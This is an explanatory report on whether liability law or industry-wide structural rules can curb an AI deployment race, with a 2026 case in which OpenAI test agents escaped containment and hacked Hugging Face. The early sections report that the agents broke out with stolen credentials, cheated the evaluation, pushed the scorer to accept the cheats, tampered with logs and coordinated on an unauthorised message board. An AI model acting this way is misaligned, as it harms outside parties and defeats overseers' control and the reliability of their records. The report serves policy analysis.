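# Liability and structural rules for AI harms, and why punishing individuals can leave incentives unchanged

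## Two ways to govern harm from AI

Liability law makes the party that caused a harm pay for it, usually afterward. Licensing rules, limits on the pace of development, taxes and profit-sharing schemes apply to every company in an industry, whether or not it has hurt anyone. Governments can use both approaches to deal with harm from artificial intelligence (AI), but people who work on AI policy disagree about how much liability can achieve on its own. Some worry that a company may accept the expected cost of lawsuits and rush to release a powerful system if beating its rivals is worth enough money.

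### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, inside a research environment meant to contain them. The agents got out onto the public internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, using stolen credentials and other means. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED explained that the models had instructions to hack, but not to leave the test or enter another company's servers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its testing.

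METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later examined what the agents had done. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The agents did all this to beat the test. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the whole evaluation. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

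California sued OpenAI in November. Who should pay for the harm will depend on ordinary legal questions, such as who caused what and how careful the company was. That leaves open why it was worth rushing such tests and the releases they prepare for. A court could decide exactly how much is owed without changing the incentives to rush.

Some evidence points to a rush. InternetUA's *OpenAI уповільнила розробку моделі Astra після інциденту зі зломом Hugging Face* (2026), relaying The Guardian, describes fierce competition between OpenAI and Anthropic to build the most advanced models and to list on the American stock market. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. This is one side's allegation, and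 neither source establishes that hurry caused this particular failure.

OpenAI's conduct afterwards is mixed evidence on whether a developer can slow down on its own. In August the company paused model testing for two weeks and kept some of its largest planned training runs on hold, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the incident and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might cross the company's own threshold for critical hacking ability. So a developer can slow down with no judgment against it, though OpenAI could presumably foresee legal trouble. By the following week, Alabama's attorney general had opened an investigation, as Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported. But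 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a statement that appears on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi: "We urgently need tools for labs and countries to coordinate on this." This suggests that one company could not comfortably slow down alone.

### The terms

A developer builds an AI model, and a deployer uses it in a product or task. In July, OpenAI was both. The examples below are invented and involve one developer, whose AI agent wipes a hospital's appointment records.

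| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liability | A legal duty to pay or suffer punishment for a harm, which courts usually settle after the harm has happened | The developer owes the hospital the cost of rebuilding its records. |
| Company liability | Liability that falls on the firm, which pays from its assets | The developer pays the hospital out of its own cash. |
| Personal liability | Liability that falls on a human being, such as an executive, engineer or operator | A court fines the executive who approved the release. |
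| Negligence | Liability only for those who took less than reasonable care | The developer pays if it skipped a test that a careful firm would have run, and otherwise owes nothing. |
| Strict liability | Liability for harm caused, however careful the defendant was | The developer pays even though it ran every test anyone knew of. |
| Externality | A cost that an activity imposes on people who have no part in deciding on it | Patients who have never heard of the developer miss their operations. |
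| Structural tool | A rule, tax or arrangement that changes the incentives of every competitor, whoever has done harm | Every developer has to pass the same outside test before it may sell agents to hospitals. |
| Deployment race | Competition in which releasing or using a system before rivals do is itself worth a great deal | The developer released in March, half tested, because a rival's agent was due in April. |

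The choice between negligence and strict liability would matter a good deal in the Hugging Face case. Under negligence, OpenAI would owe nothing if its containment and monitoring had met the standard of reasonable care, so the two sides would dispute what the company knew and when. Strict liability would make most of that dispute unnecessary. The law has traditionally applied strict liability to a few activities that stay dangerous however carefully people carry them out, such as blasting. Porcaro proposes treating advanced AI the same way in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*.

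The externality is clear here too, because Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests but did the work of stopping the attack.

One of the two models behind the agents had not been released when the harm occurred. Release approval is a common structural tool, but a rule that required approval only at release would have missed this harm.

### Two senses of "individual"

People who say that punishing individuals leaves incentives unchanged may mean human beings, such as the engineer who configured a test or the executive who approved it. Or they may mean a single firm that a court or prosecutor picks out for one harm while its competitors carry on. Florida targeted both in one lawsuit in 2026, naming OpenAI and its chief executive as defendants and claiming that the company had concealed serious risks of ChatGPT (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). When California sued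 OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, the company complained about the second kind of punishment, replying that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

Punishing an individual can leave a firm's incentives unchanged, because its reasons for hurrying remain after that person leaves. The employer may pay the fine, and whoever takes over the job faces the same deadlines and the same boss. Testing this argument requires looking inside firms to see who bears the penalty and whether successors behave differently.

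By the same argument, a firm that has paid damages still stands to gain from being first, and so do its rivals. However, a judgment against one developer shows the others what they could owe for the same conduct, so it can deter them too. Whether it does depends on how likely they think they are to cause a similar harm and have to pay for it. A rival has little reason to change its plans if it believes that its own containment is better or that the damages will be small compared with the reward for being first.

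### Where the contrast comes from

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young supplied part of the vocabulary in an essay about clothing factories, *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2006; shorter version in Young 2005). The essay contrasts a "liability model" of responsibility with a "social connection model". Under the liability model, one looks for a particular agent whose actions caused the harm and asks whether the agent acted voluntarily and knew enough about the situation. Someone who had no choice, or whose ignorance was excusable, is blamed less or not at all. Strict liability does not require fault. A corporation can be held responsible because the model treats it as one agent.

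Young thought this worked for the factory manager who breaks labour law, but less well for the system around the manager. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, who dealt with a Philippine exporter. The exporter hired a contractor, who used subcontractors, who sent some of the work out to people's homes. The retailer had over 2,000 suppliers in more than 80 countries. A factory owner can say, often truthfully, that competitors would undercut anyone who paid more or bought better ventilation. If campaigners got a factory closed, Young expected two more to open elsewhere.

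Her social connection model therefore assigns responsibility to everyone whose actions contribute to the process, without isolating a culprit and so letting the others off. It looks mainly forward, to changing a process that will go on doing harm, and people can discharge the responsibility only by acting together. It also puts the background conditions themselves in question, where the liability model takes them as normal and treats the harm as a departure from them. This last contrast carries over to AI rather well. A court deciding a negligence case asks what a reasonable developer would have done, and if every developer is hurrying, the ordinary practice against which it compares the defendant is itself hurried. (Courts can find a whole industry careless, but that is a harder case to win.)

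Other parts of Young's argument apply less well to AI. She assumed thousands or millions of contributors whose separate effects nobody can trace. Frontier AI has a handful of developers, and the trail from Hugging Face led to one of them within days. She was also writing about moral responsibility for injustice rather than deterrence, so one could accept everything she wrote and still believe that large enough damages would make developers slow down. Critics have questioned the distinction itself. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* (2014) argues that she found a new ground for holding people responsible but was mistaken to present it as a completely separate type of responsibility.

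Young's point about competition does apply to AI. She noted that a common justification for labour standards is that they let employers treat workers decently without fear of losing business to those who don't. She called liability "indispensable" for a legal system but "not sufficient" where the injustice was structural.

The AI governance researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe applied a similar idea to AI in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They began with the usual division of AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which somebody uses a system unethically. They argued that both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, and so on remedies such as better engineering, ethical guidelines and "punishing culpable individuals". They added a third category, structure, for the environment and incentives that push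 people towards risky choices. In many situations, they argued, changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the level of risk. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

They argued that AI and the structures around it affect each other. AI can change a structure for the worse. If it helped one state find another's hidden nuclear missiles, both might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if every system worked as designed. Existing structures can also make AI more dangerous. They gave the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Early commentary blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the brake because they feared that an oversensitive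 one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

The Uber case supports the structural view up to a point, because the pressures were real and would have affected any engineers in those jobs. But somebody turned off the brake, and a firm that expected to pay heavily for a death might have pushed its engineers to leave it on. The label "structural" can also do some harm. In a comment under the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. The Hugging Face break-in looks like an accident with a structural background, but neither description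 settles whether OpenAI was at fault.

### The claim, strong and weak

The strong claim is that liability cannot change the deployment race, however large the damages and however reliably courts award them. The weaker claim is that liability alone may not change the race, or may not change it enough.

Defenders of the weak form are easier to find. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some liability for developers made sense "on the way there" but would not ultimately fix the incentives to race to superintelligence, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Porcaro, who supports liability, calls the law he proposes a "puzzle piece" and concedes that it does nothing to soothe fears about human extinction.

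The strong and weak forms need different evidence. A single industry in which the prospect of damages made all the competitors hold back would refute the strong form. The weak form could survive several such cases, but a record of liability working without help from other rules would cast doubt on it. The histories of liability in banking, aviation, medicine and oil are relevant here. However, a firm can respond to the threat of damages by spending more on safety and keeping its release date. That would benefit the people it might otherwise have hurt, but it wouldn't be evidence that the race had slowed.

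Many actual tools combine liability and structural rules. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list courts, alongside legislatures and agencies, among the institutions that relieve structural pressure, because a liability rule known in advance changes what every competitor expects to pay. A duty to report incidents also combines the two, since it would bind all developers and help injured parties find out whom to sue. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and that OpenAI revealed its part on 21 July. During those five days, the public knew about a harm but could not identify a defendant.

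California's lawsuit combines the two approaches by seeking both civil penalties and an injunction, a court order that would govern OpenAI's future conduct. An injunction can directly change how a company runs its tests, which a fine for past conduct affects only indirectly. But the order would bind only OpenAI, not its rivals.

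## Who can be made to pay when an AI system does harm

Liability can influence a developer only if somebody could win a case against it. The Trump administration is relying on such cases. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules (Eastland, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026). Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). On 9 October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force warned developers to disclose incidents and repair the harm, without saying what would happen to those that didn't.

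A claimant has to sue a human being or a company, because the AI system itself is not a legal person and owns nothing. The defendant could be the user who gave the system its task, the deployer, the developer or an executive, and the case against each is different.

### What a claimant has to prove

In a negligence case, the claimant has to show that the defendant had a duty to take care, fell short of it and so caused the harm. To prove causation, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the careless act, and that it was reasonably close to the kind of harm that made the act careless. Lawyers call this second requirement proximate cause, and it depends heavily on what the defendant could have foreseen. In a product liability case, the claimant must show instead that a product had a defect and that the defect caused the harm. Some product claims carry strict liability.

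In the earlier hypothetical, a developer's agent wiped a hospital's appointment records. Suppose a clerk had told the agent only to delete duplicate bookings, but it deleted every booking for the month, and a patient missed an operation and got much worse.

The patient has little chance against the clerk, who gave a normal instruction and had no reason to expect the result. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a similar problem in copyright law. A hypothetical user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent sets up other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The usual grounds for holding the user responsible all fail, because the user did no copying, knew of none and had no practical way to supervise it. A more pointed request might make the user easier to hold responsible. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes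 an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else. He presumably knew that the class was full, but he still didn't ask the agent to hack the system.

The hospital, as deployer, is easier to hold liable. It owes its patients a duty of care, and letting an agent delete every appointment without a backup or a second approval looks careless. The patient can prove this with ordinary evidence about how the hospital set things up. But if the hospital took sensible precautions and the agent got around them, the case becomes much harder, because an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit at work, and an agent is not an employee. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, illustrated this gap at a Senate hearing. He suggested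 that any long report on the Hugging Face break-in would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

The patient could sue the developer for negligence, but would have to establish what a careful developer does. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law, courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, claimants would have to show fault in the testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and norms for all of these are still forming. Calo still thinks negligence law can push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

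A product claim avoids some of that argument but requires a defect, and the evidence of one is usually inside the developer's own systems. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel, thinks courts can often do without that evidence. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer that something was wrong without studying the software. Deleting a month of appointments seems like the same kind of event. But the inference shows only that something went wrong, so the developer can still blame the hospital's settings, whereas one company has usually made the whole car.

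Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts use the system's workings as evidence about the people behind it. Courts would infer intent from how strongly the system pursued a goal, foresight from its ability to predict consequences, and care from its safety features. They would then determine who contributed what and divide responsibility among developers, companies that modified the model, deployers and users. The approach seems most useful for judging care, because somebody chose the safety features or left them out. It is weaker on intent, since an agent can pursue a goal by means that no human wanted.

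Executives are the hardest to hold liable. Running a company does not make someone liable for everything it does, so the claimant has to connect the executive personally to the harm. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production and pushed out the model GPT-4o without enough safety review. The state brings its claims of negligence, gross negligence, strict product liability and public nuisance against both Altman and the company, but its claim of fraudulent misrepresentation against only the company. The strict liability claim looks the most ambitious, because such liability normally falls on the businesses that make and sell a product.

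### Hacking without a hacker

Criminal charges may also be hard to bring when an AI agent hacks a system. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. But as Johnson points out, nobody at the AI companies told their agents to hack anyone. Leonard Bailey, who once headed a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, said he would not be looking at a charge under the current statute. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being liable.

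Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon Law, disagrees. Kajunju told Johnson that only the first company whose agents broke out could claim not to have known this was possible, and by now there have been several. This is a strong argument in a negligence case, because a developer that knows agents sometimes hack is careless if it doesn't take precautions. The argument is weaker in a criminal case, because a developer can know that its agents might break into something without knowing that one of them is breaking into a particular server.

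### The lawsuits so far

California avoided the problem of intent by suing OpenAI in civil court under two broad state laws. One prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, and the state argues that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it ran its tests. The other covers public nuisances, meaning conduct that threatens the community, such as pollution. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta wants an injunction, civil penalties, and for OpenAI to give up any profits from the risky practices. The title of the complaint does not list damages as a remedy, so a win for California might not compensate Hugging Face.

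Attribution is unusually simple here because OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so it has no customer to blame. The California Attorney General therefore focuses on whether the harm was foreseeable, alleging that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint names two OpenAI entities and no executive, though it includes 100 placeholder defendants whom the state could identify later.

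The case also shows how hard it is to get evidence. Bonta's office says its subpoenas produced little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A patient or a small business would start with less power to obtain documents. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident.

Chatbot cases raise a harder question of causation, because the harm often depends on something the user did. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a mother sued the company, its two founders and Google over her son's suicide. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the court accepted that the app could be a product and allowed a product liability claim to proceed. The court treated the claims as concerning the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. All the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether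 the chatbot caused the death.

Altman has faced personal claims since at least November 2025, when two legal groups filed seven suits in California over harm to teenagers and adults. The groups alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was manipulative, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). These allegations resemble Florida's, and proving either set would require evidence about what Altman knew and decided.

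States have an advantage over families because a consumer protection case can focus on the company's conduct towards everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the first state action against an AI chatbot, in which Kentucky used consumer protection laws to sue Character.AI's owner. Florida's consumer protection law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, including cases where the defendant should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The total penalty depends on what a court counts as one violation.

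### The European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the defendant refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

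This would help the patient in the hospital example a good deal, but it would not have helped Hugging Face, since only human beings can claim under the directive. Companies have to rely on contracts and on national laws, which often require fault.

A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have made those fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

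### Whom the American bills would reach

Several American proposals try to close the gaps, and they choose different defendants.

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (*S. 2937*, 2025) is aimed mainly at developers. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, says the bill would classify AI systems as products. A claimant could win by proving careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. Only the defect claim carries strict liability.

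For careless design, the claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, though the court could infer a defect from the circumstances, as in Lior's red-light example. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It would also be liable in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Otherwise, the court would have to dismiss the deployer once a solvent developer was in the case. In the hospital example, this would leave the patient with a claim against the developer, where the patient has the least evidence.

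The bill fits the Hugging Face break-in badly. Its design test applies to the product "at the time of sale or distribution", and one of the models involved was unreleased. It is also unclear whether a company could sue, because the bill covers harm to businesses but lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals as those who may sue. The bill would, however, apply to new lawsuits even over harm that happened before it became law, according to the sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*.

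Hawley's second bill, with Senator Chris Murphy, deals with the intent problem directly. The AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the hacking statute to create criminal and civil liability, according to Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The bill would set separate tests for operators and developers, according to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack.

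"Should have known" is a low bar for a crime, and it would remove most of the defence that nobody intended the attack. Murphy said executives could face prison. The bill would not cover the hospital's lost appointments unless the agent had hacked something. Hawley's call for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He has had more success with a narrower bill, the GUARD Act, which passed the Judiciary Committee unanimously in April. It would create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves (Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026)).

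Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act goes further on civil liability. Her draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This matters because third parties, such as the patient and Hugging Face, never agreed to deal with the developer.

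The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, wrote a model bill for state legislatures called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable, but only for catastrophes, and would rule out the defence that a model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. It defines a catastrophe as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, the victim could collect the full amount from any of them. A developer that published a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

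The bill covers development and training as well as release, so it would apply to an escape during testing that did enough damage. But it defines a frontier developer partly by computing power, with a suggested threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a training run. The bill would not apply to a developer that built an equally dangerous model with less computing power.

The bill might reach executives too. Its definition of a developer includes any "person" who controls a developer through day-to-day authority over building or releasing models, and excludes individual board members without such authority. That exclusion would be odd if the bill covered only companies. A chief executive who personally ran model development could therefore face strict liability, although the institute's own summary describes the targets as companies.

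| Law or proposal | Who pays | What the claimant must show | Who can sue | Status, early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American negligence law | Anyone whose carelessness caused the harm | Duty, carelessness and causation | The injured party | In force |
| California's suit over Hugging Face | OpenAI | Unfair or deceptive practices, or a public nuisance | The state | Filed in November 2026 |
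| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Mainly the manufacturer | Defect, damage and causation, with some presumptions | Injured people, but not companies | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | The developer, and sometimes the deployer | Careless design, poor warnings, a broken promise or a dangerous defect | Individuals, classes and attorneys general | Senate bill |
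| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of agents that hack | Knowledge of the risk for operators; weak safeguards and actual or expected knowledge for developers | Federal and state attorneys general can prosecute | Senate bill |
| CLAIM Act | The developer | Harm from the AI, even if the developer took reasonable care | Injured third parties | House draft |
| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm from a frontier model | Victims and the state attorney general | Model bill for states |

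### Contracts that pass the cost to customers

The party that loses in court does not always pay in the end. Developers can use contracts to disclaim responsibility and push it onto smaller businesses that have little ability to test or fix the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). One way is indemnification, in which one party promises to pay another's legal costs and damages.

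Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the patient wins $2 million from the developer. The contract between the developer and the hospital cannot block the claim, because the patient never signed it. But if the hospital promised to indemnify the developer, the developer can recover the $2 million from the hospital. The hospital then pays for a fault in a model it could not inspect, and the developer loses money only if the hospital cannot pay.

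The AI LEAD Act would prohibit developers from using contracts with deployers, or terms and conditions, to waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. A developer could not, for example, make the hospital waive its right to sue. It is less clear that the Act would prohibit the indemnity in the example, which leaves the developer fully liable to the patient and only changes who pays afterwards.

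The Future of Life Institute's bill would void any contract clause that requires someone else to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the act, unless that party is also a frontier developer. It would also override terms that force victims into private arbitration. The indemnity provision may be too broad. Read literally, it would void a developer's liability insurance, because an insurer also promises to cover the developer's losses.

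## How liability is meant to change a firm's decision

Economists who study law treat liability as a price on harm. A firm that has to pay for the damage it does will spend money on prevention as long as the spending saves more than it costs. In the simplest version of the theory, a firm that cares only about its own money will be exactly as careful as everyone else would want it to be.

### The deterrence formula

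Let x be the amount a firm spends on care, H the size of the harm it might cause, and p(x) the chance that it causes that harm. More care lowers the chance, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The total cost to society is the cost of care plus the expected harm, or x + p(x)·H. The right level of care minimizes this sum. At that level, the last dollar spent on care prevents one dollar of expected harm.

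The firm considers only its own costs, which are x + q·p(x)·H, where q is the chance that it has to pay for a harm it causes. When q = 1, these equal the costs to society, x + p(x)·H, so the cheapest choice for the firm is also the best one for society. When q is lower, the firm spends too little on care. It stops once another dollar would save it less than a dollar in expected damages, even though that dollar would still reduce expected harm by nearly 1/q dollars, or nearly $3.33 if q = 0.3.

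Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer could spend $120 million on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $10 billion harm from 4% to 1%. Expected harm falls from $400 million to $100 million, so the safeguard prevents $300 million of expected harm and is well worth buying. A developer that is certain to pay for any harm will buy it. A developer that expects to pay only 30% of the time saves just $90 million in expected damages, which is less than the price, so it goes without. It would have to put its chance of paying above 40% before the safeguard made financial sense. (The $120 million leaves out anything the developer would lose if the safeguard delayed its release and a rival got ahead.)

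The standard remedy is to multiply damages by 1/q. The firm's expected payment becomes q·p(x)·(H/q), the q's cancel, and the firm again faces the full expected harm. In the example, the developer would owe about $33 billion each time it lost in court, assuming it had that much, and would again find the safeguard worth buying.

Versions of this idea go back to Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham. In modern law it is an argument about punitive damages, which a court awards on top of the victim's compensation. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the injurer had a real chance of escaping liability. In *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging*, a jury awarded motel guests with bedbug bites $5,000 each in compensation and $186,000 each in punitive damages. The total was about 38 times the harm, which fits the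 formula if the motel could expect to pay in about one case in 38.

Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, a requirement for which Calandrillo (2012) sees no economic justification. In Calandrillo's view, a defendant that has escaped liability before, even by luck, should pay extra however ordinary its conduct was, but a huge award against somebody whose behaviour was merely offensive can deter too much. If the developer in the example were certain to pay and a court still multiplied damages by 3.33, the developer would be willing to spend up to $1 billion on a safeguard that prevents $300 million of harm.

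For AI, q could be low. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that someone whose bank login is stolen may never find out that an AI system was involved, let alone which one. Even a victim who wins may not collect everything. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors, describes blame "leaking" from the company that deploys an AI system to the user, who usually has less money. Where each defendant pays only for its own share of the blame, this shift has the same effect on the company as a lower q. The paper favours letting victims collect the whole sum from any defendant at fault, even if that slows deployment.

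### Negligence and strict liability

The calculation so far assumes strict liability. Under negligence, if a court would count the safeguard as part of reasonable care, buying it removes all liability, including for the 1% risk that remains.

| Rule (invented numbers) | Expected damages without the safeguard | Expected damages with it | Saving | Does the developer pay $120m for it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
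| Strict liability, q = 1 | $400m | $100m | $300m | Yes |
| Strict liability, q = 0.3 | $120m | $30m | $90m | No |
| Strict liability, q = 0.3, damages multiplied by 1/q | $400m | $100m | $300m | Yes |
| Negligence, q = 0.3 | $120m | $0 | $120m | It breaks even |

So negligence can give a developer a stronger incentive than strict liability to take a precaution that courts are sure to require. It gives much less incentive to develop precautions that no court has thought of, because a developer that already meets the standard gains nothing by inventing a better precaution. This matters because nobody yet knows how to make the most capable AI systems reliably safe.

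Negligence also does less to control how much of a risky activity people do than how carefully they do it. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared negligence with strict liability under simple assumptions, including a legal system that costs nothing to run. In the usual example, courts consider whether a driver was speeding but not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* explains that drivers therefore keep to the speed limit but still make trips whose expected harm to others exceeds the benefit to themselves.

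Suppose the developer has bought the safeguard, the remaining expected harm is $100 million, and releasing the model would earn it $60 million. Under strict liability with q = 1, it would lose $40 million on average by releasing the model, so it holds the model back. Under negligence, it owes nothing because it has been careful, so it releases the model. Developers make this kind of choice when they decide how many models to release and how early, so the difference between the rules matters for the race to deploy.

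In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), Gabriel Weil writes that if he ran somebody over in his SUV, a court would ask whether he was drunk or texting, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle. He expects courts to judge AI developers just as narrowly, checking whether they used the established safety techniques but not whether they should have built or released such a poorly understood system at all.

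Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor and one of van der Merwe's co-authors, disputes this in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company is negligent if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also looked for cases in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. He found none, and the developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

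Ramakrishnan shows that courts can condemn a release. But a drug that nobody should take is an easy case, whereas a frontier model is useful to millions of people. A jury would have to weigh those benefits against a risk that experts cannot agree on, and would be tempted to ask instead whether the developer had run the usual tests. Weil's prediction seems more likely to be right for releases whose danger is real but disputed. Ramakrishnan's is more convincing where a model has done something outrageous, such as encouraging a child's suicide. He proposes that in those cases a jury should be able to find the developer negligent from the malfunction alone.

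Strict liability has its own weakness. A developer pays for all the harm it causes but earns only part of the benefit. Suppose the release above would also bring other people $80 million in benefits that the developer couldn't charge for. Society would then gain $40 million overall, but strict liability would still stop the release. Ramakrishnan thinks this objection is especially strong for general-purpose models, because their benefits spread widely.

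Weil, like Shavell, proposes paying developers for those benefits through subsidies and prizes while still making them pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy leaves particular choices unchanged. For example, if a developer has to pay every time somebody uses its model's answer about safe doses of a common medicine for self-harm, it will make the model refuse such questions too often, however large its grant. This reply works well for everyday information but is weaker for a model that could help somebody design a pathogen, because erring towards refusal there does little damage.

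Confining strict liability to such dangerous abilities is hard, though. Ramakrishnan points out that finding flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders, and that nobody can say at what level of skill it becomes abnormally dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's model bill avoids that problem by basing the threshold on the size of the harm. Courts also generally reserve strict liability for activities that are uncommon as well as dangerous. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that they should drop this condition. If they keep it, the argument for treating frontier AI like blasting gets weaker as more companies build dangerous models, which is roughly when the public would most need strict liability.

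### Weil's proposal

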